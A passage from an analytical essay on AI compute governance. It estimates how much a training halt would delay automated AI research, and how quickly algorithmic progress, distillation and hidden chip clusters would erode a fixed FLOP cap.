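The nine years come from two effects of roughly equal size. If more training compute and better software each account for about half of AI progress, freezing training compute halves the pace. Freezing experiment compute also slows software improvement.

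The team estimates the second effect from surveys and interviews that asked AI researchers what they would gain from more compute. Ten times the experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5. The team expects experiment compute to grow two- to threefold a year, which multiplies research effort by 1.3 to 1.55 a year. Growth in the number of researchers multiplies it by only 1.1 to 1.2. More compute therefore accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort.

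Without that growth, software progress gradually slows towards 30% of the pace it would otherwise have had, averaging about half over the first twelve years. This halves an overall pace that was already halved, so progress that would have taken three years, from 2027 to 2030, takes twelve, and the automated coder arrives in 2039.

The timing of a stop matters so much because companies keep the chips they already have and lose only those they would have added, so the loss builds up over years. In the 2029 case, the automated coder is only 1.2 years away, so software progress hardly has time to slow before it arrives. Losing the growth in training compute stretches the 1.2 years to about 2.2. Companies also enter the stop with two more years' worth of chips.

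The estimate assumes that compute stops growing for both experiments and training, but the proposals for a halt mainly limit the size of single runs. If training runs stayed at their present size while experiment compute kept growing, software would improve at its normal pace, and only the first halving would apply. By the same rough arithmetic, three years would become six, and the automated coder would arrive around 2033. A cap below the size of current runs would delay it longer, because developers would first have to make up for the lost training compute with better methods.

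The figure of 2.5 also gives a rough idea of how far behind a smaller actor would be. A group with 16 H100s has about 6,000 times less compute than a company with 100,000. If the same relationship held over that range, the group's research effort would be about 32 times smaller, even if it had as many researchers and they were just as good. About 32 such groups could match the company if they shared their results and never duplicated work. However, nobody has tested the relationship over so wide a range. The NanoGPT contestants, who said they were short of ideas and not compute, might consider this estimate too pessimistic.

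The AI Futures Project has also used a modified version of the model to compare a company that keeps all its chips but adds no more with one that keeps only a tenth of them. In the median case, the second company takes about six times as long to make the same progress, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Like the figure of 2.5, this estimate depends partly on researchers' guesses about what they would do with more or less compute.

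These forecasts are very sensitive to their assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter describes whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle is easier than the last. The 21-year difference is more than twice the delay attributed to a stop in 2027.

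In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had also changed, from late 2029 to mid-2028. If he is right, a stop at the start of 2027 would begin about a year and a half before the milestone. That is much closer to the 2029 case in the table, where the delay was about a year.

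## How long a fixed limit would hold

A legal limit in FLOP stays fixed until lawmakers change it, while the compute needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Barnett points out that this creates a problem in two stages. First, a developer can legally train the forbidden kind of model in a monitored data centre because the run now fits below the cap. Inspectors can still see the chips, so governments can respond by lowering the cap. Later, the run fits on a cluster too small to monitor, and lowering the cap achieves nothing unless inspectors can also find the cluster.

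Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A strict limit might last six or seven years at the slowest of these rates and less than two years at the fastest.

### Estimates of the yearly fall

The estimate of 3-fold comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 paper that also produced the 22,000-fold gain Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain. It starts from a formula for a model's loss:

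loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N and D are again the parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants, and E is the error that remains however large the model and its training text are. To account for progress, the researchers replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially over time, as if each parameter and token counted for more in 2023 than in 2022. They fitted the resulting equation to language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

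This estimate treats all developers in a given year as equally good, which they aren't. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, says that this assumption could bias the estimate either way, and that progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates of similar size. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4-fold a year. The other estimate, about 3-fold, comes from the falling price of running open models. This is weaker evidence about training because a developer can get roughly the same ability from a model a third the size by training it on nine times as much text. The smaller model costs much less to run, but training it takes three times as much compute.

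Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training recipe but differ in size. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

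That average is based on only twelve models, and the estimates vary between model families. The first two Llama generations give factors of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several levels of ability, it tracks how the least training compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold per year. An average that gives more weight to levels with better data was about 60-fold per year.

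The results for single levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, because some lines pass through only two or three models. A reader suspected that the high figures came from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers had used compute wastefully. Without them the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew the claim. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers tuned them to the tests.

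*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also compares two models from the same developer. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, came out seven and a half months later and was more capable. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall roughly 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, which made it more expensive to run despite its smaller size and offset some of the saving in training.

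| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, up to 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess from the literature, with post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |

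DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. MIRI predicted that a year later somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10²³. The reader who had criticised MIRI's method predicted 3 × 10²³, a 13-fold fall, so the two forecasts were close despite the disagreement about statistics. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's agreement would leave unmonitored, can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. If either prediction was roughly right, a group with that cluster could now train a model as good as DeepSeek's in a year or two.

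### From a yearly factor to a date

If a model takes C FLOP to train today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it takes C ÷ gᵗ after t years. This equals the limit L when

t = ln(C ÷ L) ÷ ln(g)

Suppose governments want to prevent an ability that would take 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods, which is the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and they cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute required would have to fall 500-fold before a run under the cap could produce that ability. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, that takes ln 500 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 3.5 years. It would have to fall 2,500-fold for sixteen H100s to complete the training in a year.

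| Yearly factor | Years until the run fits under 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 16 H100s can do it in a year | Same two figures at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 11.3 and 14.2 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 6.9 and 8.7 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 and 5.6 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 and 3.8 |

The last column assumes that a halt slows research to half its speed. A factor of 16 a year then becomes a factor of 4, since 4 × 4 = 16, and every date moves twice as far away. If better coding assistants instead doubled the pace of research everywhere, as METR thinks has happened inside Anthropic, a factor of 6 a year would become 36 and the cap of 10²⁴ would last about 1.7 years.

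The time between the stages also matters, because it is how long governments have to react once the run is legal and before it becomes invisible. They have almost eighteen months at a factor of 3 but less than five months at a factor of 60, which is not long for an international body to test models, agree on a new limit and enforce it.

The starting figure is very uncertain, but if the ability really takes ten times as much compute, the limit lasts only 2.1 years longer at a factor of 3 a year and about seven months longer at a factor of 60. Lowering the cap tenfold adds the same amount of time. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would permit the run in this example from the first day.

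### Catching up and moving ahead

MIRI's figures measure catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls after some model has reached it. They don't measure frontier progress, which is how much the best models would improve through better algorithms if compute stayed the same.

Matching an existing model is probably easier than developing new abilities. A developer can train on the existing model's answers, which is called distillation, or use the model to write and filter training data. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The developer also knows that the goal is reachable and often has a published account of how others reached it. Progress may therefore be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing abilities than at producing new ones, which *GATE*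 (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists as a limitation of the idea of effective compute.

Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models because the compute spent on the teacher doesn't appear in the student's total. MIRI thinks this is a mistake for studying how abilities spread, since existing models will help to train later ones. Both choices are reasonable, depending on the question being studied.

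Nobody could distil the assistants that an early halt is meant to prevent, because no teacher model would exist to distil from. Epoch AI notes that if developers have only trained models with up to 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce that level of ability with less compute but can't exceed it. So MIRI's rates apply fairly well to when a small group could reproduce today's best assistant, but much less well to when it could build a better one.

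If the better assistant would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods, and the compute needed falls only 3-fold a year because there is no model to copy, training it would fit under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after 7.8 years. At the catch-up rate of 60-fold a year, that would take 2.1 years. People who cite the fastest estimates to argue against a halt are therefore usually assuming that the dangerous model already exists, or that somebody outside the agreement will train it first.

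### Why a halt could change the rate

Researchers made all these measurements while companies were training larger and larger models. Three things that kept the rate high might weaken if the large training runs stopped.

Every few months a new, better frontier model appears, and smaller developers train their own models on its outputs. After a halt, they could still train on the outputs of existing frontier models, so their models could go on improving for a while, but only up to the level of those frontier models. If this method, called distillation, cuts the compute for a given ability to 3%, as it did for DistilBERT, the gain equals about two years of progress at 6-fold a year, but a developer can't get it again from the same frontier model.

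Ideas have also spread from leading companies to smaller developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with little compute will eventually catch up, but acknowledges that this could take much longer if leading companies kept their algorithms and data to themselves. Its long-run conclusion still holds as long as some progress is shared. A halt could make companies more secretive, since they would then compete mainly on algorithms. But a company that can't use its best methods in a large run might care less about guarding them.

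Growth in compute may account for some of the measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 2.1-fold a year along the path that notable models followed, but only about 1.35-fold a year for very small runs. The cap of 10²⁴ in the example would last more than eight years at the higher rate and about twenty at the lower. The lower rate applies to runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a hundred million times smaller than the cap, so it is probably far too low for a university group with a few dozen H100s.

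*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme version of this idea in a simple model. In the model, ability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. If compute stays at 100 units, ability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 as quality rises from 10 to 100. After that, better algorithms have no effect until somebody trains with more compute. If reality were anything like this, a fixed limit could hold indefinitely.

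The same paper offers a less comforting explanation. Researchers may have found methods that favour large models because they were trying to build large models. If the law kept every run small, they would look for methods that help small models, and they could find more than past experience with small models suggests.

Evidence also suggests that progress can continue without much growth in compute. Epoch AI observes that models have improved over the past year even though training runs have grown little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. It suspects data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. A small group can copy a public data set for almost nothing, but producing a new one can be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. A limit on compute wouldn't stop this work,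 although a halt that reduced the companies' income might.

None of these effects is large enough to justify a figure close to 1, at least in the first years. Smaller developers would still have today's frontier models to learn from, and they haven't yet adopted all the methods large companies already know. The yearly factor would probably start near the measured rates and fall as they had less left to copy. A single value of g can't represent that decline, so the dates in the table are more likely to be too early for new abilities than for existing ones.

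### What the open-weight lag shows

The lag between open-weight and closed models is another measure of how quickly abilities spread. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its capability index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points. Its *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

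Public tests may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares them with private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be closer to eight. But the private results are biased in the other direction. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open Chinese models through outside companies, whose setup mistakes can make a model look worse than it is.

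Coding is one area where open models have become useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 when it drew wide attention in January 2025. They think two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

Once a closed product has an ability, an open model that anyone can download will probably have it within a year. This is a problem for a government that plans to contain a dangerous assistant only after it exists. But the short delay is weak evidence that a university group or a start-up could make such an assistant, because most people who download an open model had no part in training it. Large companies with thousands of chips developed some of the leading open models, and training models such as DeepSeek-V3 took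 more compute than MIRI's cap would allow.

The lag also measures time, not compute. An open model that matches a closed one four months later may have taken a hundredth of the compute or just as much, and its developer may just have started later. Estimating how fast a cap would erode requires knowing how much compute each model took, and companies are publishing less about that over time.

Under a halt, the lag would shrink because the frontier would stop advancing, while any open developer still able to make progress would move closer to it. But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also stop these developers from training models the way they do now. To catch up legally, they would need to cut training compute 500-fold, as in the example, so the four-month lag doesn't predict how long the cap would hold.

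### Lowering the limit

Scher and colleagues intend their thresholds to change as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3-fold a year, a cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP and kept pace would be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years. At 10-fold a year, it would be 10²¹ FLOP, which three H100s can perform in about ten days. Each tenfold reduction in the cap also extends it to groups with a tenth of the budget. At MIRI's price per operation, a run at 10²² FLOP would cost around ten thousand dollars, which many university departments can afford.

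Lowering the limit in the agreement is easy compared with enforcing it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing forbidden work on monitored chips, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain reasonably effective as the limit falls. Inspectors monitor each chip separately, and in an emergency they can cut the power to a whole site. New chips come from very few factories, so governments can follow them from production to installation. A lower limit would make both jobs more expensive but still possible.

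Below some size, hidden groups of chips become impossible to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. By one estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than that, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the power needed for 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary businesses use electricity in the same range. Smaller sites are also harder to identify by their cooling equipment, since one with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A program that one researcher trained to recognise data centres in satellite pictures found every one above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed every one below.

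The unmonitored cluster in the earlier calculation had sixteen H100s because that is MIRI's legal limit. Someone breaking the limit would use as many chips as inspectors are likely to miss. In the next table, the requirement is still 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the hidden chips are assumed to run for a year at 40% of peak speed.

| Hidden cluster | Compute in a year | Years until that is enough, at a yearly factor of 3 | 6 | 16 | 60 |
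|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 H100s | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 H100s | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 H100 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

If governments could reliably find only clusters above 1,000 H100s, the limit would fail 1 to 3.5 years after the halt began, regardless of the legal limit on smaller clusters. If they could reliably find clusters as small as 100 H100s, it would fail after 1.5 to 5.5 years. Better detection can therefore delay failure longer than a lower cap can, but detection is the part of enforcement that nobody yet knows how to do well.

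The chips for a hidden cluster already exist. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary use by firms that nobody has asked about their chips. If governments tracked all new chips from the day an agreement began, the unaccounted-for stock couldn't grow, and inspectors would have to search for it only once.

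That works only if the agreement covers small clusters from the start. Suppose it lets people keep up to sixteen H100s without telling anyone, and five years later governments want to lower the limit to four. They would have to find thousands of unregistered clusters that were legal when their owners bought them. Registering every chip at the beginning would avoid this problem, but it would bring many more businesses and universities into a system that most of them would see no reason for at the time.

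Even registering every chip stops helping once a single chip is enough for the run. Once sixteen H100s can do the run in a year, one H100 will be able to do it two and a half years later if the requirement falls by a factor of 3 a year, or one year later if it falls by a factor of 16. Governments would then have to slow the fall by restricting research. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a research ban would slow it, and no one else has a good estimate. If a ban halved the rate, it would take about nineteen years for a single H100 to be enough at a starting factor of 3 a year, but only about five at a factor of 60.
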